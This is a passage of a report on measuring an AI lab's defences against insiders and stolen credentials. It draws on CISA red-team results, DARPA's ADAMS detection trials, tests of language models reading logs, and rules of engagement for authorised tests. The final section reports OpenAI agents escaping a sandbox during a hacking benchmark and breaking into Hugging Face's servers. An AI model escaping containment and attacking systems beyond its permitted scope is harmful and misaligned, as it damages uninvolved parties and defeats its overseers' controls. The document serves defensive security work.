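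The lab should also count the ordinary bugs that the blue team wrongly calls deliberate. If the team makes this mistake with 1 bug in 20, the exercise will produce about one false accusation. At that rate, a lab that fixes 2,000 bugs a year would have 100 false accusations and perhaps one real saboteur or none. Investigators should therefore look for more evidence about a suspicious bug before anyone confronts the engineer.

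Time to restore is the time from the blue team's first report of a fault until the pipeline is working again from a clean state. To count as clean, the pipeline must use the approved data, settings and code, and the model must come from a snapshot older than the fault. Measuring this time may show that the lab deletes snapshots too soon. If the lab keeps them for seven days and a fault goes unnoticed for ten, it has to restart the run from the beginning.

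Hidden behaviour needs another check. The control team knows the made-up phrase, so it can ask the restored model about it and see whether the nonsense word comes back. In a real case nobody would know the trigger, so the blue team would have to rely on its records to show that the model was never trained on the poisoned data. If those records are incomplete, it should go back to an earlier snapshot, even though this means repeating more training.

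The team may also find that every job appears in the log under the same machine account, because the scheduler runs them all under its own login. The team would then know exactly what was changed but not who changed it. The lab can fix this by making the scheduler record which person's account submitted each job, though that doesn't prove who was using the account.

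## Shared and stolen credentials: what CISA's red teams found

An access log records which account was used but not who used it. That could be a colleague of the account's owner, an outsider or any member of a team that shares the login. Some of the most detailed public evidence on how well organisations notice misused credentials comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US federal networks and critical infrastructure such as water and power. Its red teams break into real organisations with their permission, and it publishes some of the results.

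CISA's testers begin as outsiders. Once inside, they work largely through the accounts of real employees and programs, so the defenders have the same problem as they would with a dishonest colleague. The organisations tested, which CISA doesn't name, provided public services and infrastructure and did not build AI models.

### Five organisations in four reports

CISA (2023) describes a three-month test in 2022, requested by a large infrastructure operator with sites across the United States. The red team first tried to reach sensitive systems undetected, then staged 13 events that working defences ought to catch, such as sending a gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside machine. The operator reported no reaction to ten of the events. In the other three, a computer that was collecting account data was isolated, antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four employees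 reported a fake ransomware attack. CISA considered the operator's security mature. The operator paid for regular penetration tests, and the red team found no easy way in through any of its more than three million internet addresses.

In 2023 CISA tested a large federal agency for about eight months without warning its defenders beforehand. After five months the security team did not appear to be investigating, so CISA told it about the intrusion. They spent the remaining three months on a purple-team exercise, working together to improve detection.

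CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) covers another three-month test that an infrastructure operator requested, again with 13 staged events. The red team got in through a remote-control program that an earlier outside security test had apparently left on a web server. CISA thought the leftover program so dangerous that it formally notified the operator. The operator's defenders then found much of the team's activity on their Linux servers and, over several weeks, removed the team from all but four machines. The test doesn't show whether they would have started looking without the notice.

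CISA published its newest report on 25 August 2026. According to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), CISA tested a government services body and a water utility at the same time, with nearly identical methods. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that the utility's staff isolated the first affected machines in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. Nobody at the government body responded, and the testers read its security staff's messages to find out whether they had been discovered.

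CISA's red team eventually took full control of both organisations' networks, according to *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026). The headline *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) therefore makes the water utility's result sound better than it was. After the utility blocked the first attempts, the testers continued from an "assumed breach", starting again with access already in hand. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the utility's defenders then caught only a portion of what followed. This weaker result is more relevant to a lab because an insider also begins with access.

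| Organisation | Test | What defenders noticed | What they missed | CISA's main advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-site operator | Three months in 2022, 13 staged events | Three of the events | The quiet intrusion and ten events | Learn what normal activity looks like; use logins that resist phishing; test regularly |
| Federal agency | Eight months in 2023, five of them covert | Scattered alerts and odd traffic | The extent of the intrusion | Several layers of defence; barriers inside the network; alerts based on behaviour |
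| Operator in the 2024 report | Three months, 13 staged events | Much of the activity on Linux, after CISA's notice | Most of the activity on Windows | Network monitoring; training and resources for staff; action on known flaws |
| Government services body | Same time and methods as the utility | Nothing that they acted on | The whole intrusion | Better-tuned alerts; fewer barriers between teams; controls suited to the cloud |
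| Water utility | Same time and methods as the government body | First intrusions, within 20 minutes | Part of the later activity | The same advice |

CISA publishes only some of its assessments, so these results don't show how common the failures are.

### Accounts with too much access and secrets in the open

At the multi-site operator, several ordinary user accounts had administrator rights on important servers. The red team needed only one of these accounts to start taking over the network. It later used the operator's device-management software, which can install programs on thousands of computers and which nobody was monitoring for misuse. CISA recommends separate accounts for administrative work, with rights that start on request and end automatically. Anthropic requires similar time-limited access for model weights, and CISA's recommendation would extend it to the systems that run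 everything else.

The federal agency's identity system blocked several common ways of misusing credentials, but only for accounts enrolled in it. Two powerful service accounts (logins for programs rather than people) were not enrolled, and their passwords were more than eight years old. The red team found passwords for several such accounts in a readable file that a former employee had left on an open shared drive. The identity system would probably have passed a test that used an ordinary account, so a tester should begin with the accounts that are not enrolled.

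The operator in the 2024 report kept the personal folders of hundreds of Linux users on shared storage. Someone had switched off a default protection there to accommodate a few old systems, so the red team could read everyone's files from one compromised server. It collected 61 private keys and a readable password. IntelFusions reports that, at the government services body, the team found cloud keys that never expired.

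Some credential controls worked. The red team could not crack any of 610 service account passwords at the multi-site operator, and a request for a second login factor kept it out of one of its two main targets.

Frequent password changes are less useful than they seem. The same operator probably made employees change their passwords every 60 days, and the red team watched one user change only the last character. CISA advises against scheduled changes for passwords that people memorise. That advice doesn't apply to secrets that only machines use, because nobody has to remember them. At one site, the operator had gone more than a decade without changing the password of the account that signs its network's login tickets. CISA recommends changing it every 6 to 12 months.

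### Alerts, logs and teams

The federal agency's security software caught and quarantined the first phishing program, but the security team didn't always read the alerts as part of its daily routine. Security software at the operator in the 2024 report also stopped a phishing program, and nobody read the alert. In both cases, the defenders missed their earliest chance to learn that someone was trying to get in.

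At the government services body, analysts had far too many alerts to read. According to IT Pro's *The perfect SOC*, they closed one caused by the red team because nobody could work out who owned the server. Suppose an organisation gets 1,000 alerts a day, five of them caused by an intruder, and analysts can read 100 chosen at random. They have a 41 percent chance of reading at least one of the five. If better rules cut the total to 200 but keep those five, the chance rises to 97 percent with the same staff. A list of who owns each server would also help and costs very little.

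Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig told IT Pro that the gap between the two organisations "had nothing to do with tools or maturity". That is probably too strong, since a well-tuned alert system is itself a sign of maturity. CISA's milder conclusion, as Bennet summarises it, is that processes, communication and structure matter as much as tools.

An alert can also be switched off without anyone realising. When the red team created new administrator accounts at the operator in the 2024 report, the rule that should have detected this was disabled. Staff turned it on, the team repeated the action, and the alert appeared. This is a good model for a low-effort retest because finding the fault, fixing it and confirming the fix all happened within one assessment.

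Incomplete logs made the federal agency's investigation harder. The agency kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days, and CISA's team had been inside the network for five months before it announced itself, so those logs would no longer have covered at least the first two months. Equipment faults and limited network capacity left other gaps. The defenders also did not collect one kind of network record because they believed their parent organisation was monitoring it. A lab can check for this kind of misunderstanding by asking each team to show a recent entry from every log it relies on.

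The agency's teams also failed to share what they knew. System administrators spent weeks investigating suspicious traffic without the security team knowing, and the official incident report left out their work. Security staff discussed their investigations through accounts on the network that the red team controlled. A lab should therefore have a separate way to communicate during an investigation. This matters even more when the suspect is an insider, who may be on the ordinary mailing list.

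Security staff at the operator in the 2024 report had already warned about the flaw in the web server, but leadership had given the repair a low priority.

The federal agency removed more than 30 percent of its service accounts as unnecessary and rebuilt groups of servers from scratch. According to CISA, it had also changed more than 85 percent of service-account passwords by the time of the report. The agency responded faster to known techniques during the joint phase, but CISA describes no second covert test, so there is no evidence on whether the defenders would notice a new intruder unprompted.

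### The same weaknesses at an AI lab

Service accounts are hard to avoid at an AI lab, because training jobs run for weeks without anyone logged in. If several engineers know a service account's password, the lab can't remove one person's access without changing the password for everyone. A safer system gives each job a temporary credential in the name of the engineer who started it. A tester can check this by picking ten recent jobs and asking the operations team who started each one.

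Researchers also leave keys in notebooks, which mix code, results and comments. A key pasted in for a quick experiment can stay there for years and spread whenever someone copies the notebook. The red team found its 61 keys on shared storage much like that of a research cluster, where hundreds of people keep files in neighbouring folders. A scanning program can search notebooks, code and chat messages for text that looks like a key. It should search old versions too, since deleting a key from the current file leaves it in the history. A later section covers secrets exposed inside OpenAI.

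The security of contractors' logins depends partly on another company. The red team moved from the federal agency's network through a partner organisation to a machine at a third organisation, helped by weak service-account passwords. CISA notes that audits rarely test such connections, because the networks have different owners and legal agreements hinder testing. A lab can at least compare its active contractor accounts with its current contracts every week. Each account should have a responsible employee and an end date, so that forgotten access expires automatically.

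If an AI agent uses a researcher's own token (a string of characters that stands in for a login), the log records everything the agent does under the researcher's name. An agent should have its own identity, access only to what its task needs, and a token that expires when the task ends. The log should record both the agent and the person who started it.

Alerts based on unusual behaviour will probably work less well for agents than for other programs. Defenders at the operator in the 2024 report noticed a misused administrator key because it was used to log in at unusual times and for unusual durations. Such alerts work for a backup program that runs at 2 a.m. every night. A coding agent may work at any hour and open hundreds of files in a few minutes, so almost any pattern can look normal. Narrow permissions therefore matter more for agents. To test them, a tester can ask an agent to read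 a decoy file outside its task, and can try the agent's token after the task is over. The system should refuse both requests.

### A simulation with a lent login, a stolen session and a leaked key

A lab can test all this without using any employee's real password. The control team creates a user account for an invented researcher and a dummy service account, gives both the permissions of a normal project, and fills that project with decoy files. Volunteers then use the accounts for ordinary work for a month, so that the monitoring software has a history to compare later behaviour with. The invented researcher also needs a personnel record and a manager, played by someone on the control team, so that an analyst has somebody to call.

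In the lent-login variant, the volunteer who normally uses the researcher's account gives the password and security key to a second volunteer. The stolen-session variant uses a session token, which a website gives the browser after a login so that the user needn't enter her password on every page. Anyone with a copy of the token can skip the password and the security key. The control team copies the test account's token to a second computer that the lab owns. For the leaked key, the team puts a key for the service account in a shared notebook and has a volunteer use it the next day.

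The time limits in the table are illustrative.

| Variant | What defenders should notice | Time to recognise | Time to revoke everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lent login, used from another city | A device that doesn't belong to the account; two people active under one name | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| Stolen session | One session on two computers | 5 minutes, by software | 5 minutes, by software |
| Leaked key, before anyone uses it | A key in a shared notebook | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
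| Leaked key in use | A service account working from an unfamiliar machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |

The lent login is likely to be the hardest to catch. If the lab allows only approved devices, its systems should reject the second volunteer's laptop at once. The control team should record that as a pass for the defences, then repeat the test with the first volunteer's laptop lent as well. The device, password and security key will then all be correct, so the only sign left for the defenders is that the account is doing unfamiliar work, and they may well miss it. Colleagues might do better than software if they see the wrong person at the desk, although a colleague can also help the insider, as the employee who scanned Linwei Ding's badge at Google did.

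When an analyst suspects that a credential has been lent or stolen, she should phone its owner on the number in the personnel record, because a chat message to the account might reach whoever is misusing it. The control team can test whether analysts do this by having the second volunteer answer any messages with a plausible excuse.

The exercise should also include an innocent case, in which a volunteer gets a new approved laptop, travels to another office and works late. The defenders may well ask her about it, but if they suspend her access, they should restore it within minutes. If every business trip locks somebody out for a day, managers will soon ask for exceptions.

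Testers should also vary their methods from one round to the next. The federal agency's defenders were used to catching internal red teams that used familiar techniques, and CISA found that unfamiliar techniques avoided nearly all of their detection rules.

Afterwards, the control team has to delete every account, key and token it created. The test accounts should expire automatically in case somebody forgets. In the 2024 report, the red team got in through a remote-control program that an earlier security test had left on a web server.

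### How long revocation takes

Revocation time runs from the decision to cut off a credential until the last system rejects it. To measure it, the control team can have a small program try each test credential on every relevant system once a minute until all of them reject it. The program does nothing except open a harmless file. The average time across systems is a poor measure, because a thief may need only one system that still accepts the credential.

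Changing a password often leaves other access in place. CISA said that private keys at the federal agency would have kept working after the passwords were changed. The defenders therefore also have to end active sessions, cancel any keys the account has created and stop any agents it has started. Before the test, the invented researcher should create one extra key and start one agent, so the lab can see whether the defenders disable both.

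Many systems check a credential only when its token comes up for renewal. If tokens last one hour and the lab revokes access at a random moment, a system will accept the old token for another 30 minutes on average. With 12 systems whose tokens started at different times, the last token will expire after about 55 minutes on average (60 × 12/13). At the 10 Mbit/s limit from the earlier example, a thief could take more than 4 gigabytes in that time. This is a small part of a large model but more than twenty times the estimated size of the documents Ding took. To protect documents, a lab needs systems that check for revocation continuously, or tokens that expire much sooner for sensitive files.

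Revoking access takes even longer without a central list of accounts. The operator in the 2024 report had no such list for its Linux machines, so its defenders had to query each machine by hand for traces of the intruder. If a lab had 300 such servers and removing an account from each took two minutes, one person would need ten hours to finish.

Some credentials can't be replaced quickly even with good tools. To cancel the password that signs a Windows network's login tickets, staff have to change it twice, and CISA advises waiting longer than a ticket's lifetime (ten hours by default) between the two changes. A lab that has never practised this might think the first change had shut the intruder out.

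Staff may also hesitate to revoke a credential because other work depends on it. To contain a real attack, the defenders at the operator in the 2024 report would have had to shut down a critical server, interrupting hundreds of systems. The simulation can reproduce this on a small scale if the control team makes a harmless nightly job depend on the leaked key. The defenders then have to find that job and give it a new key. If they delay revocation because they don't know what will break, the lab needs a record of which jobs use which keys.

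### Phishing tests and training

Many organisations respond to stolen credentials by training employees to recognise phishing, messages that trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful program. They often send fake phishing messages and give a short lesson to anyone who falls for one. In the UC San Diego Health study, published in 2025, researchers tested this approach by randomly assigning about 19,500 employees to different kinds of training or to none, and sending ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. On average, the trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of the untrained employees. The researchers also found no significant link between employees' failure rate and how recently they had completed their annual security course.

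A benefit this small hardly protects an organisation, because an attacker usually needs only one success. If an attacker writes to 20 employees and each has a 10 percent chance of falling for the message, the chance that at least one does is 88 percent. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3 percent, the attacker still succeeds 82 percent of the time.

CISA's tests support the same conclusion, although they involved far fewer people. At the multi-site operator, two of the first seven targets let the red team in. At the federal agency, the team needed only one employee to get in. In the 2024 report, one of 13 targets made the same mistake and ran two harmful programs, but a technical control stopped both, so that attempt failed.

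The right technical fix depends on whether the message leads to a fake login page or a harmful program. A physical security key protects against a fake login page, since the response it gives to one website is useless on another. It doesn't protect against a harmful program, which was how CISA's testers got in, so a lab also needs to restrict which programs can run. Neither measure stops an employee from lending her login, and a security key doesn't protect a session that someone copies after the login. For these cases, a lab needs to limit access to approved devices, keep sessions short and revoke access quickly.

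CISA still recommends regular phishing training and exercises. The San Diego results don't make all training pointless, since researchers at an AI lab may differ from hospital staff and a better course might work better. Those results also measure only whether people fall for a message, and a lab should care at least as much about whether they report it. In the 2024 report, only two of the nine employees who saw the fake ransomware reported it, and one kept closing the program and carried on working. Yet those two reports were enough for the defenders to identify every affected machine. Teaching people whom to call, and thanking them when they do, seems more useful than teaching them to spot suspicious links.

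A lab can change its phishing tests by asking a volunteer to click on purpose, using one of the invented accounts. It can then check whether the technical controls stop the attempt and whether an analyst reads the alert. This takes one person a few minutes and doesn't embarrass anyone. If the click gives the red team access, the lab should fix that weakness before paying for more training, because somebody will eventually click by mistake.

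## Measuring detection: simulated insiders in real company logs

CISA staged 13 events at each of two infrastructure operators. These were enough to reveal gaps, but too few to estimate how often the defenders would succeed. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for a larger set of trials through its Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS) programme, which hid the records of invented insiders in a real company's logs. The results appeared between 2013 and 2017. The software is dated, but a lab could still use the method.

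### How ADAMS hid its insiders

The logs came from a company of about 5,500 people, which the researchers were not allowed to name. Monitoring software on the employees' computers recorded about 1,000 actions per person per day, including logins, file access, emails, instant messages, printing and web browsing. The data provider replaced names with codes. According to Georgia Tech, one of the universities involved, the people in the programme's data had explicitly agreed to be monitored.

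*Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data* (Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, 2014) describes how a separate red team, led by the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote scenarios based on past insider cases. For each role in a scenario, the team chose a real employee whose job and habits fitted it, then added invented records to that person's real ones. The simulated insider therefore kept doing ordinary work, as a real one would.

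The detection teams received one month of data at a time. They did not know how many insiders it contained, who the insiders were or what they had done, and they got the answers only after submitting their results. Insiders made up about 0.2 percent of employees, and their harmful activity appeared in about 0.08 percent of user-days (a user-day is everything one person did in one day).

### What the detection teams found

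*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) covers the first two months, with 13 simulated insiders in the first and 6 in the second. In the main scenario, three colleagues stole company secrets to start their own firm. The software ranked user-days by how unusual they looked. It did best when it compared each day with the same person's other days.

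The researchers measured the rankings by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen insider day ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They reported values of up to 0.979, but a detector with a high AUC can still place few insider days at the top of its ranking. In September 2012 one detector had an AUC of 0.970, yet only 2 of its top 50 user-days belonged to the simulated insiders. Another, designed to find the leader of a group of thieves, had an AUC of only 0.806 but put 9 insider days in its top 50. An analyst with time to check 50 entries would have found more insider days with the second.

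Senator and colleagues also found that measures of behaviour that were weak alone could be useful in combination. When they removed 29 of their 83 measures because those 29 varied little between user-days, the AUC of one detector fell from 0.970 to 0.793. A lab that watches only a few striking signs, such as huge downloads, may therefore miss a lot of insider activity.

*Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (Young, Memory and colleagues, 2014) covered eight months of company logs, with 27 simulated instances of 13 scenarios. The October 2012 logs included two groups of three conspirators, and the records of each group's theft made up about 0.0003 percent of that month's records. An analyst reading down the best detector's list would have reached one group at the 13th entry and the other at the 17th, out of roughly 150,000 user-days. One such lead might be enough, because an investigator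 can follow it to the other conspirators.

However, the best detector changed from month to month, and the researchers could identify it only after seeing the answers. They therefore also combined many detectors into one ranking without using the answers. The combined ranking's monthly AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 and was always at least 90 percent of the best single detector's. It generally beat the detectors built for particular kinds of insider.

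*Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports results for 16 months and 54 instances of 28 scenarios, including the sale of login credentials and theft by screenshot. The combined ranking had an average AUC of 0.85 in both the earlier and the later months. This is good evidence that a general search for unusual behaviour can work on schemes its designers did not expect. But an AUC of 0.85 means that, on average, 15 percent of ordinary user-days rank above a randomly chosen insider day, or about 22,500 in a month with 150,000 user-days.

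Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the true rate of false alarms, because they treated everyone except the simulated insiders as innocent. That was reasonable because real insiders are rare, but if the software had found a real thief, they would have counted it as a false alarm. They had also set up a version for security staff to evaluate, but gave no detection results for it.

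### The synthetic CERT data

ADAMS also produced a wholly artificial data set, which researchers can use without invading anyone's privacy. It is known as CERT, after the Carnegie Mellon team, and has become one of the most widely used data sets in the field. Insiders are far more common in some of its releases than they were in ADAMS. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), release 4.2 has 70 insiders among 1,000 employees (7 percent) and release 5.2 has 99 among 2,000 (5 percent).

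Glasser and Lindauer, who helped make the data, wrote in *Bridging the Gap* (2013) that they had no comparable real data to copy, so their choice of settings was "largely ad hoc". Their data was also much cleaner than the real logs that ADAMS later used, in which sensors fail and records contradict each other.

The invented employees follow rules that the designers considered plausible, such as becoming less punctual when their job satisfaction drops. Software trained on the data could score well by treating late arrivals as a warning of theft, whether or not real thieves tend to arrive late. Glasser and Lindauer concluded that synthetic data can confirm that software finds the heaviest users of USB drives, but can't show that heavy users are more likely to be malicious.

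A detector tuned to CERT may therefore do worse elsewhere. Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge-IT*, cites a test in which Yu and colleagues used language models to simulate staff at three kinds of company. Existing detection methods averaged an F1 score of 0.99 on CERT but 0.83 on the new data. F1 combines the share of insiders caught with the share of alerts that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Both data sets are artificial, so the drop doesn't show how the methods would do at a real firm, but it is a good reason to distrust a near-perfect score on CERT.

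### Recent scores and language models that read logs

Flynt also reports that Song and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on descriptions of employees' behaviour. It reached an F1 of 0.894 on CERT release 6.2, the best result there that Flynt knew of. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin's *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) treats each person's actions as a sequence, and Flynt gives its accuracy as 96.6 percent on several CERT releases combined.

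Accuracy is not very informative when insiders are rare. On release 4.2, software that never raised an alarm would correctly classify 93 percent of employees and more than 99.9 percent of individual actions. Scores from different releases, or for different units such as days and people, are hard to compare. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) says its scores are not directly comparable with Song's for these reasons. The share of insider records also affects comparisons. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) had language models search artificial system messages, 1 percent of which came from insiders, over 3,000 times the share in the ADAMS thefts of October 2012.

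Flynt tested ten language models on 51 days of artificial logs, messages and emails. The main scores cover two insiders, a disgruntled employee and a data thief. All ten models caught both, but eight also accused an innocent employee, Chris. The thief had phoned Chris and tricked him, and 17 minutes later somebody logged in to his account from an unfamiliar device. The eight models connected the call with the login but still treated Chris as a suspect. Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 cleared him because his own normal session that day did not fit the strange one. Accusing Chris accounts for the whole difference between the eight models' F1 of 0.80 and the other two's 1.0.

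Models with the same score can also create very different workloads. On data from before either insider had done anything wrong, DeepSeek v3.2 flagged 1 of 48 innocent employees and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39. Both ended with an F1 of 0.80 because a second stage of the test removed most of the false alarms.

The ranking of the models means little because it rests on two insiders and one decisive mistake, and newer models may do better. The test was also easier than real work because some log entries contained hints that ordinary logs would lack, such as a field linking the last step of a theft to the day it began. The careless third insider put a password or key in a code submission and did nothing else suspicious, so a rule that required two warning signs excluded him. Flynt's system needed a separate scanner for exposed secrets, and a lab would too.

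### Why most alerts point to innocent people

Even good software will mostly flag innocent people if insiders are rare enough. Take an invented company with 5,500 staff, five of them insiders. Its software catches four of the five and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 5,495. That gives 4 true alerts and about 55 false ones, so only about 7 percent of alerts are true:

4 ÷ (4 + 55) ≈ 0.07

Catching the fifth insider would raise this share only to about 8 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to 42 percent. A lab in this position should therefore work on false alarms first, as long as it can reduce them without losing true alerts.

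If each alert takes three hours to check, 59 alerts take 177 hours, more than a month's work for one investigator. With a new list every month, that person would never catch up. A quick second check can help if it uses different evidence, such as whether the files belonged to the employee's current project. A second program that reads the same logs would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. If the second check cleared 95 percent of the innocent people and none of the four insiders, about seven cases would be left, four of them real.

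The figures matter even more to the people flagged, because suspending everyone on the list would mean suspending about 14 innocent employees for every insider. Such an alert justifies a discreet look at the records, but hardly a suspension or an accusation. It is much weaker evidence than a confirmed transfer to a private account, which justified a full search in the Ding case.

False alarms also tend to involve the same people repeatedly. An engineer who works at night, or an administrator who opens thousands of files, may look unusual every month. The investigator should record the innocent explanation so that the next alert takes minutes to close. The explanation should expire, because an insider could otherwise use it to hide real misuse. The lab should keep cleared alerts out of personnel files, where a manager might mistake five false alarms for a pattern of misconduct.

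### How much ten successes prove

Suppose a lab stages ten independent thefts and its defenders detect all ten. At 95 percent confidence, the lab can rule out only miss rates above about 26 percent. Defenders who miss 26 percent of thefts would still detect ten in a row about 5 percent of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05.

After n detections and no misses, the highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

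| Simulated thefts, all detected | Miss rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent |
| 5 | 45 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 30 | 10 percent |
| 59 | 5 percent |
| 299 | 1 percent |

A single successful run of the decoy-weights simulation therefore gives almost no information about how often the defenders would succeed. Results that include some failures are also uncertain. If a blue team finds 9 of 12 seeded training faults, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 43 to 95 percent.

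The trials also have to be independent. Ten copies of one theft, staged on the same afternoon and reviewed by the same analyst, are closer to one trial than to ten. The lab should vary the volunteer, the day, the shift and the method. Few labs will stage 59 full thefts, and even ADAMS had only 54 instances in 16 months of data. A lab can insert log records for most trials and reserve full simulations for what records can't test, such as whether a colleague questions a strange request.

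### Insiders who adapt and scenarios nobody wrote

These calculations apply only to thefts like the ones in the test. A real insider may hear how the lab caught a colleague and choose another method, which a scripted insider cannot do. CISA's testers could change their approach as they went, and a lab can make its own exercises partly adaptive by telling the volunteer which alarms stopped the previous attempt.

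An insider may also work slowly. Young and colleagues point out that someone who starts gradually can make harmful activity part of the software's baseline for normal behaviour. This is especially dangerous for detectors that compare people with their own past, which did well in ADAMS. Each ADAMS scenario also had to fit within one calendar month. CERT had found that two-thirds of known insider cases develop in less than a month, but the other third take longer, and Linwei Ding's first series of uploads at Google lasted almost a year.

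Testers can also only test scenarios they think of. In the first ADAMS results, a detector for unusual web browsing did badly because the simulated insiders did little on the web. It might have done very well against a thief who used a file-sharing site. Neither the red team nor the researchers claimed their scenarios were complete.

ADAMS partly dealt with this by keeping the people who wrote the scenarios apart from those who built the detectors. A lab should do the same, because a security engineer who does both will tend to test what the software already looks for. It should also ask people outside the security team for ideas, since a researcher who works with model weights every day may know a route that no security engineer has considered. The lab can hold back a few of these scenarios until it has adjusted its detectors, then use them to check that the detectors don't only catch the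 earlier ones.

### What a lab should measure

Four measures cover most of what a lab needs to report. The examples are invented.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share detected | Staged acts that a defender recognised, divided by all staged acts | 15 of 20, or 75 percent | Counting an alert that nobody read |
| Time to detect | Time from the first harmful act until a defender recognises it | Median of 9 hours; 5 acts never detected | Averaging only the acts that defenders detected |
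| False alarms per investigator | Alerts closed as innocent in a month, divided by the number of investigators | 60 alerts, 3 investigators: 20 each | Counting only the days of the test |
| Share of planned scenarios covered | Scenarios tested at least once, divided by all those on the lab's list | 9 of 12, or 75 percent | Removing difficult scenarios from the list |

A lab should report the number of trials and false alarms along with the share of simulated insiders it detected. If it detected 15 of 20, the plausible range for its true detection rate is about 51 to 91 percent, so a rise to 17 of 20 next year could easily be luck. Without the false alarms, readers can't tell whether the software detected insiders only because it flags everybody.

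The median time to detect should include missed acts, counted as taking longer to detect than any of the others. Otherwise, defenders who catch four thefts within an hour and never notice six more will have a median of less than an hour. Time to detect should also include the time the software needs. The ADAMS research system processed a month of data at a time, and its slowest runs took 10 days to load the data, 2 to calculate the measures of behaviour and 7 to run the detectors. A theft on the first of the month might not have appeared in the ranking for seven weeks. A later version for security staff ran every week.

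The share of scenarios covered shows how much of its own plan the lab has tested. Because the lab writes the list of scenarios, it should report the list's length and any changes since the previous round. If a lab adds three scenarios, its coverage will fall even though it now knows more about the threats.

False alarms are the hardest to count correctly. Unlike the ADAMS researchers, a lab can investigate each alert and ask the employee's manager about it. But the investigators may close a real case because the insider gave a convincing excuse. A lab can estimate how often this happens by including a few simulated insiders with prepared excuses and counting how many the investigators clear.

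## When a test does harm: authorisation, limits and the 2026 incidents

Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, two testers from the security firm Coalfire Labs, spent about 20 hours in jail in 2019 over a break-in that the state of Iowa had hired them to attempt. On 11 September they set off an alarm at the Dallas County courthouse and told the deputies who responded that they were testing its security. State officials confirmed this, but the sheriff arrested them anyway, according to Slashdot's *After Six Years, Two Pentesters Arrested in Iowa Receive $600,000 Settlement*. KrebsOnSecurity reported that they faced burglary charges and bail of $100,000.

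The testers had written permission from the Iowa Judicial Branch. The permission allowed physical attacks, including picking locks, as long as they did no significant damage, according to Briefly's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) states that it covered five locations. But the permission came from the state, and the courthouse and sheriff belonged to the county. Local law enforcement kept alleging illegal conduct even after prosecutors had reduced the charges to trespassing. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2020. State legislators were also angry, and they accused the judicial officials who had ordered the test, according to Business Record's *Arrested security testers sue Dallas County, sheriff*.

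The testers sued the county and its sheriff, Chad Leonard, for wrongful arrest and defamation, and settled for $600,000 in January 2026. They say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised, but there was no ruling on whether the state could permit a break-in at a county courthouse. According to the announcement, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026), the two were arrested even though six law enforcement officials had already told them they were free to go.

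### What the rules of engagement have to settle

A lab can easily make the same mistake about ownership. It may rent its offices and cloud servers, and a contractor's laptop may belong to the contractor's employer. Its chief executive can authorise a test of the lab's own storage for model weights, but not a break-in through the landlord's lobby. The rules of engagement should therefore list every building, system and account in the test, with written consent from each owner.

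The letter authorising a test should also name people who can confirm the test at any hour. A guard or police officer should look up their numbers independently, for example in the lab's directory, because a real intruder could carry a forged letter with an accomplice's number on it. For a physical test, the control team can tell the local police in advance without telling the guards whose response it wants to measure.

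The table applies these rules to the decoy-weights simulation described earlier. The details are invented.

| Clause | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner's consent | The lab and its cloud provider each sign for the systems they own |
| Scope | One decoy file, one volunteer's account and one lab-owned server, from 3 to 14 March; everything else is off limits |
| Named contacts | Two members of the control team, one of them always on call |
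| Forbidden acts | No real weights, no colleague's personal account, no threats or bribes |
| Stop conditions | Data reaches an unlisted address, a real incident begins, an uninvolved employee faces suspension, or 24 hours pass |
| Data handling | The team keeps logs for 90 days and removes the names of bystanders |
| Clean-up | Someone who took no part in the test checks that the decoy, test accounts and keys are gone |

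The scope should list what testers may touch, because no list of forbidden targets can be complete. The person watching the test should also have the authority to end it when a stop condition is met, because the test may do damage while they wait for an executive's approval. The control team has this authority here, and a later section describes its role in the formal tests that banks undergo.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

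In July 2026 an OpenAI test harmed a company that had not agreed to take part. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, to measure how well its models could attack software. It had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have, so the results would show the models' full ability. The AI agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

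Both barriers failed. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

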